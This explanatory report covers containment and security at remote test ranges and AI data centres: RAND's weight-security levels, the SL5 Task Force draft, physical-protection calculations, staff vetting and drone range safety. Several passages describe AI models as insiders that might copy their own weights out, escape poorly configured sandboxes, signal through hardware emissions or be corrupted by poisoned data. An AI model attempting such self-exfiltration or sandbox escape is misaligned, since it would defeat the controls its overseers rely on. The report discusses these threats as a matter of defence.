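# Containment and Security at Isolated AI and Robotics Research Sites

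## Isolated sites, and what has to be contained

An isolated site is a research site separated from its surroundings by distance, physical barriers, a disconnected network, or a combination of these. Armies use such sites to test uncrewed aircraft and vehicles, and civil agencies use them to test robots. Technology companies train AI models in data centres that share some of these features. The people who run these sites must keep the machines and models contained, as well as guard against thieves, saboteurs and spies.

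The second job is containment, which means keeping a machine or model, and its effects, inside a set boundary. An escape occurs when a machine moves, or a model acts, beyond that boundary for any reason, with or without intent. A drone that loses its radio link and drifts over a public road has escaped. So has a model that sends commands to a third party's server because an engineer left a connection open, even if no copy of the model leaves the building.

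### Proving grounds, robot fields and data centres

The US Army's Yuma Proving Ground, in the desert of south-western Arizona, has more than 838,000 acres of land (1,300 square miles) and nearly 2,000 square miles of restricted airspace, according to its official page, *YPG Premier*. Drone developers come for the airspace, as Schauer (2023) explains in *Private industry customers can utilize U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground*. In ordinary US airspace, an uncrewed aircraft needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which can take months to get. The certificate covers one exact configuration, so a developer who changes the aircraft after a test has to apply again. An early prototype can hardly meet the conditions, and the regulator is unlikely to approve a deliberate worst-case test. Yuma can host both because the land under its airspace is far from any town. Companies including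 General Atomics and Facebook have paid to test there. The Army also tests driverless ground vehicles at Yuma, including in staged collisions with dummy pedestrians and cyclists, according to the U.S. Army's *Yuma Proving Ground at the forefront of autonomous vehicle testing*.

In 2021 the Army Research Laboratory opened a robotics campus on the Graces Quarters peninsula, on the edge of Baltimore, where the Army once tested munitions. According to the U.S. Army, the laboratory uses about 200 of the roughly 700 acres there. Ponder, Gonzalez and Porto (2025) report in *Unmanned, unmatched* that the campus is now used for research on autonomous systems, AI and robotics, and that the laboratory has built robots that use generative AI to understand and answer natural language. Containing such robots means keeping both the machine and its AI model inside the same boundary.

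The Fukushima Robot Test Field in Japan is a civil counterpart. It opened in March 2020 as part of the recovery from the 2011 earthquake and nuclear disaster. Fukushima Innovation Coast Promotion Organization's *Fukushima Robot Test Field* (2026) describes a main site of about 50 hectares in an industrial park at Minamisoma and a second runway about 13 kilometres away at Namie. Engineers can test robots in a mock chemical plant, a small artificial town and a field of debris. Drones have an airfield inside a net 150 metres long, 80 wide and 15 high. Japan's Civil Aeronautics Act does not apply there, so operators can fly at night or drop objects without applying first. Riskier trials, such as forced landings, take place in a buffer zone around the runway. Flights between the two sites need individual approval, and radar towers near both ends monitor the route.

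The most capable AI models, called frontier models, are trained in data centres, which are warehouses full of processors. The largest American programme is Stargate, a $500 billion project of the AI developer OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment firm SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) tracked the project's seven US sites using satellite images and public filings. As of April 2026, the campus at Abilene, Texas, had an estimated four of its eight buildings running and drew about 0.6 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects the seven sites together to exceed 9 gigawatts, close to New York City's peak demand.

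### Remote, fenced, disconnected

People easily confuse three senses of "isolated." A site is remote if it is far from other people and buildings, fenced if barriers and guards control who gets in, and disconnected if no network links its systems to the outside. Engineers call this last condition an air gap.

Yuma is remote and fenced, and visitors without a military or government card go through a criminal-records check at the gate, which normally takes no more than 15 minutes. Even so, the proving ground has nearly 600 permanent radio frequencies and more than 1,000 temporary ones in a given month, according to Schauer's 2023 account, because testers need radio to steer aircraft and collect data. The Fukushima field is less remote, and its managers make no attempt to disconnect it. It has network ports beside both runways, and commercial operators have put 5G base stations in the mock town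 and the mock plant. This is reasonable for a site meant to stop falling drones from hitting people.

The confusion matters more with data centres. Developers put the big new ones where they can get land and electricity. At least three of the Stargate sites will burn natural gas on the premises, which avoids the long wait for a grid connection. According to Data Center Frontier's *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus*, a majority of planned US data centres are now in rural areas, mainly because power is available there. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Inside the Urban Machine* seems to contradict this, finding that 97.5% of 4,283 US data centres sit inside metropolitan or micropolitan areas. Much of the gap comes from what each source counts. The NYU study covers data centres in general rather than new AI campuses, and its statistical areas follow county lines, so they include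 a lot of farmland. Pew Research Center (2026) separated planned sites from existing ones and sorted them by the Census Bureau's urban-rural classification instead.

These buildings have very good network connections, even where they look isolated. Microsoft's Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta are several states apart, a distance that Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* attributes to the need for land and power, yet they work on the same training job. Each processor handles a slice of the training data and shares its result with all the others, and then they all update the model together, so one slow link leaves the rest idle. To prevent that, Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated optical fibre. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes one elastic system in which operators can shift work from site to site. The same sites also run models for customers around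 the world. A private fibre network is less exposed than the public internet, but it is not an air gap.

### Inward and outward threats

The most valuable thing an attacker can take from an AI data centre is a set of weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up a model, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids this expense and needs only the model's general design, which is hard to keep secret anyway, and enough computing power to run it, at an estimated cost in 2024 of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The thief can also run the model without the owner's monitoring or restrictions. RAND counted at least one case,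 and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irretrievably.

The inward threats are theft, sabotage and spying. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes attackers who tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation, and attackers who measure a chip's electromagnetic or power emissions to work out its encryption keys. Spying can also be done with a camera. In *Airspace a precious commodity at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground*, Schauer (2025) quotes the airfield manager on the danger of having buildings nearby from which people could take photographs. Some inward threats need no break-in, because they come from insiders, who misuse their legitimate access. An insider can be an AI model as well as an employee.

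Outward threats begin inside the boundary. A vehicle or aircraft may leave its range, or a model may act on computers that belong to someone else. A chatbot that only returns text depends on a reader to act on it, but an agent, an AI model that works through many steps and uses tools such as a browser or a command line, can affect other systems directly. Developers usually confine an agent to a sandbox, a restricted computing environment for running untrusted code or models. If the operators misconfigure the sandbox or the agent finds a gap in it, the agent can reach outside systems even though its weights have not moved, as happened in the containment failures of 2026.

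Weight exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights out of a site, by a person or by the model itself. It is a problem for both security and containment, so some of the most useful defences help with both. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and moving them unnoticed is difficult. Hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave the weight store therefore slows both a spy with a stolen password and a model trying to copy itself. Cutting network connections removes ways in and out, and staff who monitor traffic can catch either kind of attempt. Empty land also helps with both, since at Yuma it keeps falling prototypes away from people and gives an observer few places to hide.

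Other measures either keep intruders out or contain what is inside, but not both. A fence and a gate check stop intruders but have no effect on a drone overhead or a network packet. Vetting suppliers and shielding chips against eavesdropping also protect only against outsiders. Fukushima's net protects the neighbours from the drone but would barely delay an intruder. A sandbox contains a running agent but doesn't stop someone from copying the weights from storage. The two aims sometimes conflict. Yuma's main airfield needs 3,000 feet of fairly flat land beyond the runway and another 2,000 feet clear of obstructions, which the airfield manager describes as "no fences, no posts, no houses, nothing".

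### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how well an AI site resists attack now uses the scale from RAND's 2024 study. The study combined published evidence with interviews of 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It first identified 38 attack vectors for stealing model weights, in nine categories. These range from common crimes, such as guessing passwords or bribing an employee, to armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND also points to a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The list includes "digital access to air-gapped networks", so even a disconnected system can be vulnerable.

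RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and had the experts rate how feasible each attack would be for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The experts assumed the target was an average technology company with ordinary protection. These ratings helped set the security levels, where a defence against an attack is generally added at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably beyond OC1 to OC3 but within reach of OC4 or OC5, and a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

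| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Typical measures that the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1): hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Access logs, multifactor login, a cloud provider's normal building security |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts (OC2) | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
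| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Copy-resistant software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups (OC4), which can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

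Each level includes everything below it. The levels address insiders only from SL3 up, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. RAND's claims are also more cautious at the top. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. This caution reflects disagreement among the experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL1 to SL3 therefore rest on fairly settled practice, while SL4 and SL5 are better read as informed proposals. RAND says that the measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

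SL5 is the level on the scale that requires strict isolation. The weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when the model is in production use. This exception is large because a company that sells access to a model has to keep it online, which RAND names as a constraint on how far anyone can isolate a commercial model. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

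### Extending the scale to the models themselves

RAND's study is mainly about people stealing weights, including by copying or mimicking them, and it leaves out sabotage of a model and misuse through its normal interface. Its security levels also don't cover a model that attacks outside systems without moving its own weights. A site could therefore meet SL4 against foreign spies and still have a badly built sandbox.

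Later work has tried to fill this gap. The SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, brings together about 50 people from AI companies, government and the data centre industry to write a standard for the top level. Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* starts from RAND's 38 vectors and five levels but states the goal as "strong security and containment", and the group's draft standard turns that goal into a network design. Speaking as co-lead of the task force, Thiergart (2025) argued in her talk *Security* that operators should treat AI models as a new type of insider that might try to copy itself out or take control of the data centre. She does not think containment can hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, but she supports it because it gives people time to find something better.

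Thiergart also estimated informally that in May 2025 most of the leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, a few of the most advanced had perhaps begun on parts of SL4, and some were much lower. This is one well-placed person's impression, since no company publishes such a rating. Outsiders have little to check it against, because IAPS found at the time of its study that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. The task force wants American laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. It thinks that, on the default path, AI systems will probably be automating AI research before any laboratory reaches that point.

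## Keeping intruders and insiders out: perimeter, buildings, staff and suppliers

Engineers at nuclear sites worked on stopping determined intruders long before AI laboratories had model weights to protect, and the laboratories now borrow their methods. These engineers assume that a well-equipped attacker will eventually get through any fence or wall. A barrier delays the attacker, which helps only if guards know about the intrusion and can arrive before the attacker finishes. The US training presentation *PPS Design and Security Areas* (2025) uses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) definition of a physical protection system as an integrated set of measures "intended to prevent the completion of a malicious act", so a system can succeed even if an intruder gets over the fence.

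### Detect, delay, respond

A physical protection system has three functions: detection, delay and response. Detection runs from a sensor going off to a person confirming that the alarm is real. Fences, doors, walls and locks provide delay. Response means that enough guards reach the intruders in time and defeat them. Matter, Rodriguez and colleagues (2007) explain how to combine the three in one estimate in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a text from an international training course run by Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

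Guards can stop an intruder only if the delay remaining after detection is longer than their response time. To check this, an analyst starts at the target and works outwards, adding up the delays until the total exceeds the response time. The last sensor an intruder passes before reaching that point is the critical detection point, and any alarm closer to the target comes too late. Delay before detection doesn't help the guards, so a vault door that takes an hour to cut open gives no protection if nobody notices the cutting. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025) therefore lists "delay after detection" among its principles.

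The chance of interrupting the intruder then depends only on the sensors that act early enough:

P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₖ)

Here P₁ to Pₖ are the detection chances of the sensors up to and including the critical detection point. Each bracket is the chance that one sensor misses, so the product is the chance that all of them miss. The guards also have to win the encounter, so the effectiveness of the system is:

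P(effectiveness) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation)

Suppose an intruder has to pass three sensors with detection chances of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. If all three are far enough from the target for guards to respond in time, the chance that they all miss is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, so the chance of interruption is 0.97. If the third sensor, the best of the three, is too close to the target, only the other two count. The chance that both miss is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the chance of interruption falls to 0.85. If guards win nine encounters in ten, effectiveness falls from about 0.87 to about 0.77.

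The Sandia course includes a timed example in which a saboteur wants to destroy a pump and guards need 120 seconds to arrive.

| Saboteur's task | Delay (seconds) | Chance of detection | Time left after the task (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get through the fence | 6 | 0.1 | 308 |
| Get through the outer door | 84 | 0.6 | 224 |
| Get through the wall | 120 | 0.7 | 104 |
| Get through the inner door | 84 | 0.9 | 20 |
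| Destroy the pump | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |

The example places detection at the end of each task. The loss of the pump is certain to be noticed, but too late to stop it. The chance of detecting the saboteur earlier is almost 99%. However, only detection at the fence or the outer door leaves the guards the 120 seconds they need to respond, so the chance of interruption is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64. Small changes in timing have large effects. If the guards could arrive in 100 seconds, detection at the wall would also be early enough, and the chance of interruption would rise to 0.89. Another 30 seconds of delay at the pump would achieve the same without any change to the guards. The course combines three improvements (a 40-second response, the extra delay at the pump and a better sensor on the outer door) and reaches 0.997.

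A small increase in the guards' response time can also reduce the chance of interruption to zero. In another of the course's examples, the chance stays at 0.6 for any response time up to six minutes but drops to zero at seven, because intruders face only six and a half minutes of delay after triggering the only useful sensor.

Real sites have many routes to each target. Analysts draw the site as a set of concentric areas, list every door, duct, window, tunnel and helicopter approach between them, and use software to find the route where an attacker is least likely to be interrupted. They rate the whole site by that route because they assume a competent attacker will find it. For theft, they can count the time the thief needs to get out as well as in, which gives the guards longer to respond. Data centre operators should be cautious about counting that extra time, because an intruder who plants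 a device on a network cable may not need to carry anything out, as a uranium thief would. The stricter goal described in the course, stopping the thief before the target leaves its place, suits data better.

Multiplying the sensors' chances of missing an intruder is valid only if the sensors fail independently. Matter, Rodriguez and colleagues also call it a "now-discredited" method to multiply the chance of interruption from one model by a chance of neutralisation from another, cruder one, though they use it in class because it is quick. Professional analysts write a detailed attack scenario and test it with simulations, tabletop exercises or mock battles between guards and pretend attackers. The formulas are more reliable for finding the weak point in a design than for certifying that a site is 87% safe.

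### Break-ins and strikes

Each sensor's chance of detection is itself the product of three probabilities, namely that the sensor reacts, that the signal reaches the control room, and that somebody there judges it correctly. That judgement failed in 2012 at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, where the United States stores weapons-grade uranium. Before dawn on 28 July, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the outer wall of the uranium storehouse, where they painted slogans and hit the wall with hammers. A month later, the US Department of Energy's Inspector General published the official inquiry, which criticised the guards' response to alarms and the site's failure to maintain critical equipment. One important camera had been out of order for about six months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and mistook it for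 maintenance work.

The activists did not get into the storehouse and had no means of doing so. The site had fences, sensors, cameras and armed guards, and its calculated chance of interrupting intruders must have been high. However, all its sensors depended on the same guards and the same maintenance budget. This exposed the site to what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several layers of protection at once. If guards have learned to expect false alarms and already ignore three sensors, adding a fourth raises the calculated chance of interruption without making the site more secure.

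Data centres have since been attacked by drones. In March 2026 Amazon Web Services reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. Fences don't delay a drone, and a saboteur doesn't need to get out afterwards. Guards on the ground could have done little to stop the strikes. A private owner can spread its work over several sites so that it could withstand losing one, but it has to rely on a government for air defence.

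### The building

The most detailed public plan for an AI building comes from the SL5 Task Force, which aims for the highest security level on RAND's scale. The group published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. It concentrated on measures that take years to arrange, reasoning that a laboratory cannot add them quickly once it discovers it needs them. It planned for an attack by about 1,000 experts with years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion and the help of a state.

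They take their building standards from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They divide a site into red zones, where protected information may be present, and black zones, which have no network path to it. Both can be in the same building. Any computer that can reach the protected network has to be in a red zone, whether it is in a remote data centre or a research office in San Francisco. A laboratory would therefore have to rebuild its offices as well as its data centres.

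The walls, floor and ceiling of a red zone join without gaps, and the walls block sound. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must be shielded and impossible to open. Pipes and air ducts may not leave holes in the barrier. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, where they prove their identity in more than one way while sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind them. They may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

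Every entry point has an alarm, and motion sensors cover the space inside. Guards have to respond within 15 minutes if the secrets are locked in approved containers, and within 5 minutes if they are not. A running rack of processors can't be locked in a safe, so the 5-minute limit presumably applies to a data centre. Under Sandia's rule, the designer then has to delay intruders for more than five minutes after they reach the sensors.

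Much of the construction protects against attackers who measure the equipment's radio signals and power fluctuations from outside the building. The countermeasures, known by the US government's code name TEMPEST, include metal shielding around the room and equipment that smooths the power line. For the racks that process the most sensitive weights, Thiergart and colleagues add a shielded enclosure that weakens signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. They also want the enclosure for containment, because an advanced model might learn to send messages out by varying its hardware's emissions. They have not settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

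The draft is stricter than the intelligence agencies on one point, the protection of cables. An ordinary secure room needs armoured, alarmed cable ducts only for unencrypted traffic. The draft requires them for all traffic from the weight enclaves, the innermost part of the network, that leaves a red zone, even when it is encrypted.

Commercial practice lags behind this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* reviewed existing standards and found that they rarely recommend enough protection against leaked signals outside classified settings. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles*, published in July 2026, lays the groundwork for best practices on physical security, which the association's advisory board has not yet written.

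The draft has two weaknesses. The first is that ICD 705 applies only in part, and how much of it applies depends on whether a laboratory worries mainly about theft of weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage, stolen research and the models themselves. Two laboratories could therefore follow the draft and end up with quite different buildings. The second is that a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that the building meets the rules. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because the officer works for the people who want to start the next training run.

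### Staff

An insider with a badge passes the fence, the vestibule and the inner door without being slowed or setting off an alarm, so the chances of detection in the formula fall to nearly zero and the barriers' delay times no longer count. The Sandia course therefore covers insiders in a separate analysis, which includes both those who act alone and those who help an outside team.

Thiergart and colleagues sort every job into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how close it brings a person to the weights and to critical infrastructure. RAND's five security levels are separate and rate sites. SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for the few custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of Form SF-86, the questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. At the two highest levels, vetters also interview the candidate and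 people who know them. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

Staff obligations also increase with SenL. Staff at SenL-1 and SenL-2 sign a confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. From SenL-3 they also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and from SenL-4 they give notice of travel. SenL-5 staff also accept restrictions on what they do after they leave.

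Only SenL-5 staff may enter a red zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times, a practice called two-person integrity that comes from the handling of nuclear weapons. In the terms of the Sandia model, it puts a human sensor beside the target, where an insider has already passed all the other sensors. Everybody else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort, who logs what they do. Any operation on the weights also needs approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce this by splitting an encryption key so that neither person can act alone.

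The rule works against a single bribed or angry employee but fails if the two people collude, which a company can make harder by rotating the pairs. It also takes up a lot of staff time. Technicians in a large data centre replace broken parts all the time, and under the draft each visit to a red zone occupies some of the most heavily vetted people in the company. A laboratory under commercial pressure will be tempted to hand out SenL-5 status more freely, which would defeat its purpose.

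The plan presents vetting with less confidence than any of its other measures. It describes its system as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearances, but calls private vetting inherently limited. A company can consult only sources that are legally open to it, while the attacker in the threat model is a state that can spend years preparing a candidate with a clean history. The plan suggests involving the government through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements and new legislation. It leaves open how to vet foreign nationals to an equivalent standard, and how far a company can monitor its staff in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. The monitoring question matters in practice because several of the leading American laboratories are based in California.

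Government vetting would help, but it would not catch everyone. Officials with the highest US clearances have spied for other countries, some for decades. This is a reason to spend on two-person control and split keys first, because they limit the damage a wrongly cleared person can do.

The draft also covers insider threats from misaligned AI models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Background checks have no equivalent for models, but the draft expects defences against states to address much of this threat. It leaves measures specific to misaligned models to later versions.

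### Suppliers and shared buildings

Thiergart and colleagues warn that a hardware backdoor added during manufacturing can bypass every other security mechanism. They recommend applying existing US supply-chain guidance in full. Under that guidance, a laboratory keeps an inventory of its suppliers, ranks them by how critical their products are, and writes its security requirements into contracts that also bind subcontractors. It buys from approved manufacturers, preferably more than one for each critical part. Inspectors use X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests to check components for counterfeits and tampering, before first use and at intervals afterwards.

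Before accepting a delivery of AI processors, the laboratory tests a sample to verify that the security features work, for example that a chip will not run software without a valid signature. Sampling works well for catching a fault that affects a whole production run, but it would probably miss a few altered chips. If an attacker alters 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000 and the laboratory tests 1,000 at random, it has about one chance in ten of testing any of the altered ones. Tamper-evident design and control over the factory and the shipping route therefore matter more than inspection on arrival. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme could supply some components from vetted factories, but it is open only to companies with government contracts.

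The draft also treats data as a supply. A model learns from outside text, code and images, and an attacker can plant material in them that makes the model misbehave later. Under the draft, all outside data first enters a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens the data there, lets clean items through and holds back suspicious ones, and people then review all or a sample of those held back. The laboratory also records which version of the screening software checked which data, so that it can repeat the check when the software improves.

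This procedure is sound, but its middle step is weak. Thiergart and colleagues state that the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated attackers and that fixing this requires research breakthroughs. Human review helps little, because reviewers mostly see what the software has already flagged. For now, the staging area protects against known tricks and careless attackers.

Shared buildings combine the problems of suppliers and staff. Many AI companies rent space or computing power in data centres run by another firm, sometimes alongside other tenants. The landlord's technicians maintain the power, cooling and fire suppression, and any of them may need to enter a tenant's area at short notice. Under the SL5 rules they would need an escort every time. The draft does not yet specify how far red zones at different places must separate their power, cooling and fire systems.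 A saboteur who can stop the cooling can make the processors shut down or overheat without entering the red zone. To guard against this, a laboratory probably has to control the whole building, or at least the plant that serves its part of it.

Service companies need the same scrutiny as hardware makers, as an outside testing firm's misconfiguration showed in the containment failures of 2026.

### Knowledge that walls cannot hold

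The methods for making a better AI model are harder to guard than its weights, which are files that a laboratory can keep in one guarded room. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study from July 2026, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues examine how such methods leak. They define algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a new way of training a model or of cleaning its data. Between 2012 and 2023, these improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months.

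Unlike stolen weights, a stolen insight can't be run, and the thief needs processors, data and skilled engineers to make use of it. But it can improve every model the thief trains from then on. It is also far smaller than a set of weights, so limits on outgoing data can't stop someone from leaking an idea that fits into a few sentences. The study's example is the attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models and which a researcher could give away in an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

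The study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as RAND's earlier work on model weights. Six are new, and five of those involve watching or talking to people: surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of staff in conversation, and recruiting or questioning former employees. The sixth is planting training data that makes a model collect or leak secrets. The study also identifies a risk from internal AI tools, since a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show one team's secret to a member of another team who only asked for help.

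Twenty experts in AI and security judged how feasible each attack would be for each of RAND's five classes of attacker. They rated several attacks that rely on defenders' mistakes as feasible even for amateurs, including those that use exposed passwords, badly configured systems and leaks through former employees. They ranked human intelligence, which ranges from bribery and seduction to friendly questions at a conference, as the highest-priority threat. Twenty opinions are thin evidence for precise scores, and half of the experts contributed without attending the workshop. Still, the finding about mistakes matches ordinary experience in computer security and is easier to believe than the ratings of what a top intelligence service could do.

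Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then propose five insight security levels, each matched to one class of attacker. Each level supplements suitable protection for the weights. The two lowest consist mostly of good corporate practice. The third adds formal classification of secrets, an insider-threat programme and divided networks. At the top two, researchers work in isolated, shielded facilities after government-standard vetting, and accept limits on remote work, travel and communication.

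The main tool at every level above the lowest is compartmentalisation, which means that each person learns only what the job requires. If a spy recruits one researcher, the laboratory loses only one piece of the method. But strict compartments also prevent researchers from combining ideas from different teams, which is how they make progress. The study predicts that security and productivity will conflict more over insights than over weights, because protecting insights restricts daily conversation.

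Whether a laboratory should protect its insights at the upper levels depends on how long they stay valuable. Some give a lead of only a few weeks before a rival finds the same thing or something better, and slowing research to protect them would hurt the laboratory more than theft would. The case for protection is much stronger when rivals are unlikely to discover a method soon, or when the method makes a dangerous capability cheap. RAND lets laboratories choose different levels for weights and insights, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. This is a sensible split for a company that cannot afford high security for both, because physical security protects files much better than ideas. A laboratory that wants the upper levels for its insights has to start years ahead and will probably need government help with vetting and buildings.

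## Keeping autonomous machines on the test range

A test range needs a way to stop an autonomous machine before it reaches people. Engineers work out how far the machine can travel from the moment something goes wrong until it stops. They keep at least that much land, air or water clear, and they fit equipment that shortens the distance.

### The cleared area

US military ranges, including Yuma, agree on common safety rules through the Range Commanders Council. For experimental drones, commanders use its advisory document *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), which offers three ways to protect people on the ground. The simplest is to fly only over unoccupied land, which the range confirms by watching it or fencing it. If the route crosses inhabited land, the expected number of casualties has to stay below one per million flight hours. If the team has too little data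 to calculate that number, the commander may rely on judgement, but only when there is a compelling need for the test.

In its simplest form, the calculation multiplies three things:

expected casualties per hour = chance of a crash per hour × area the wreck endangers × people per unit of area

Suppose a prototype crashes once every 1,000 flight hours and its wreck endangers 100 square metres. Over land with 10 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.001 people on average. Multiplying by the crash rate gives one casualty per million flight hours, which is exactly the limit. Ten people per square kilometre is already sparse countryside, and a new aircraft may well crash more often than this one. Its developers also can't know the crash rate until they have flown it for many hours. Most early testing therefore has to take place over empty land.

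Rockets, missiles and artillery come under a separate document, the Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), which limits risk per mission instead of per hour. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury or death, and expected casualties among the whole public may not exceed one per 10,000 missions. People who work on the mission may face ten times the individual risk. The council treats these limits as a fallback because it wants ranges to aim for complete containment even when a flight malfunctions.

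Civil drone operators in Europe use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation regulators. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, adopted version 2.5 in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, a rate chosen to match crewed aviation. The American target for drones uses the same number but is somewhat stricter because it also counts serious injuries.

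### How far a machine travels before it stops

A ground vehicle keeps moving at full speed until its brakes engage, and then it slows down. If v is its speed, t the total delay and a the braking deceleration, the distance is:

d = vt + v²/2a

A vehicle moving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a delay of 1.5 seconds before it brakes at 4 m/s², travels about 51 metres before stopping. It covers 22.5 metres during the delay and about 28 metres while braking. The delay includes the time it takes for an operator to notice the problem and press the button, the radio to transmit the signal, and the brakes to respond. Doubling the speed roughly triples the total distance, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

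The area that must be cleared for an aircraft depends mostly on how the operator ends the flight. If the operator cuts the engine of an aircraft flying at 40 m/s at a height of 300 metres, and its glide ratio is 10:1, it travels 10 metres forward for every metre it loses in height and can come down about 3 kilometres away. If the operator instead destroys its ability to fly, it falls like a thrown stone for √(2 × 300 / 9.81), or about 7.8 seconds, and travels about 313 metres forward, ignoring drag. If the aircraft could come down in any direction, cutting only the engine would require a cleared area about 90 times larger.

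| Machine and conditions | Distance before it comes to rest |
|---|---|
| Ground vehicle at 15 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² | 51 m |
| Same vehicle on loose ground, braking at 2 m/s² | 79 m |
| Same vehicle at 30 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² | 158 m |
| Aircraft at 300 m and 40 m/s, flight ended outright | 313 m |
| Same aircraft under a parachute, sinking at 5 m/s in a 10 m/s wind | 600 m |
| Same aircraft gliding with its engine off | 3,000 m |

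In this example, a parachute softens the impact but roughly doubles the distance the aircraft travels, because the wind has a full minute to carry it. A parachute may be a good choice over a large desert range, where it saves an expensive prototype, but a poor one near a town.

### Geofences and lost links

A geofence is a boundary set in coordinates that a vehicle's own systems are meant to enforce. The onboard computer compares the vehicle's position with the boundary and turns it back, stops it or lands it before it crosses. The computer has to act early. If the ground vehicle in the example has to stay inside a line, the brake signal must come about 51 metres before it, plus a margin for errors in the position reading. (If software sends the signal without waiting for an operator, the delay is shorter and so is the distance.)

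Many commercial drones run the geofence inside the autopilot, so an autopilot fault can disable the geofence too. NASA's Langley Research Center built Safeguard, a separate device with its own electronics, to avoid this. Safeguard determines the aircraft's position independently and continually predicts where the aircraft would land if it lost power. As the predicted landing point nears the boundary, the device warns the autopilot so that it can turn away. If the aircraft keeps going, Safeguard cuts the motors. NASA's engineers checked its core calculations with mathematical proof as well as testing, which is practical because the device performs so few functions.

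SORA builds similar margins into the airspace. The operator plans a route inside a "flight geography" and adds a contingency volume, where the drone can recover from a problem. The flight geography and contingency volume together form the operational volume. A strip of ground around it, called the ground risk buffer, is where a drone that has left the volume should come down. The requirements have three levels of robustness, depending on the drone and how many people are nearby.

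The UK's version of the rules, the Civil Aviation Authority's *COR*, requires that a drone leave its operational volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours at the low and medium levels, and less than once in 10,000 at the high level. Operators can instead show that no single failure of a given likelihood would take the drone outside. One exit in 1,000 hours is a lenient limit, since a fleet flying 10,000 hours a year could have nearly ten. It is tolerable only because the operator must end the flight immediately after an exit, while the drone is still over the buffer.

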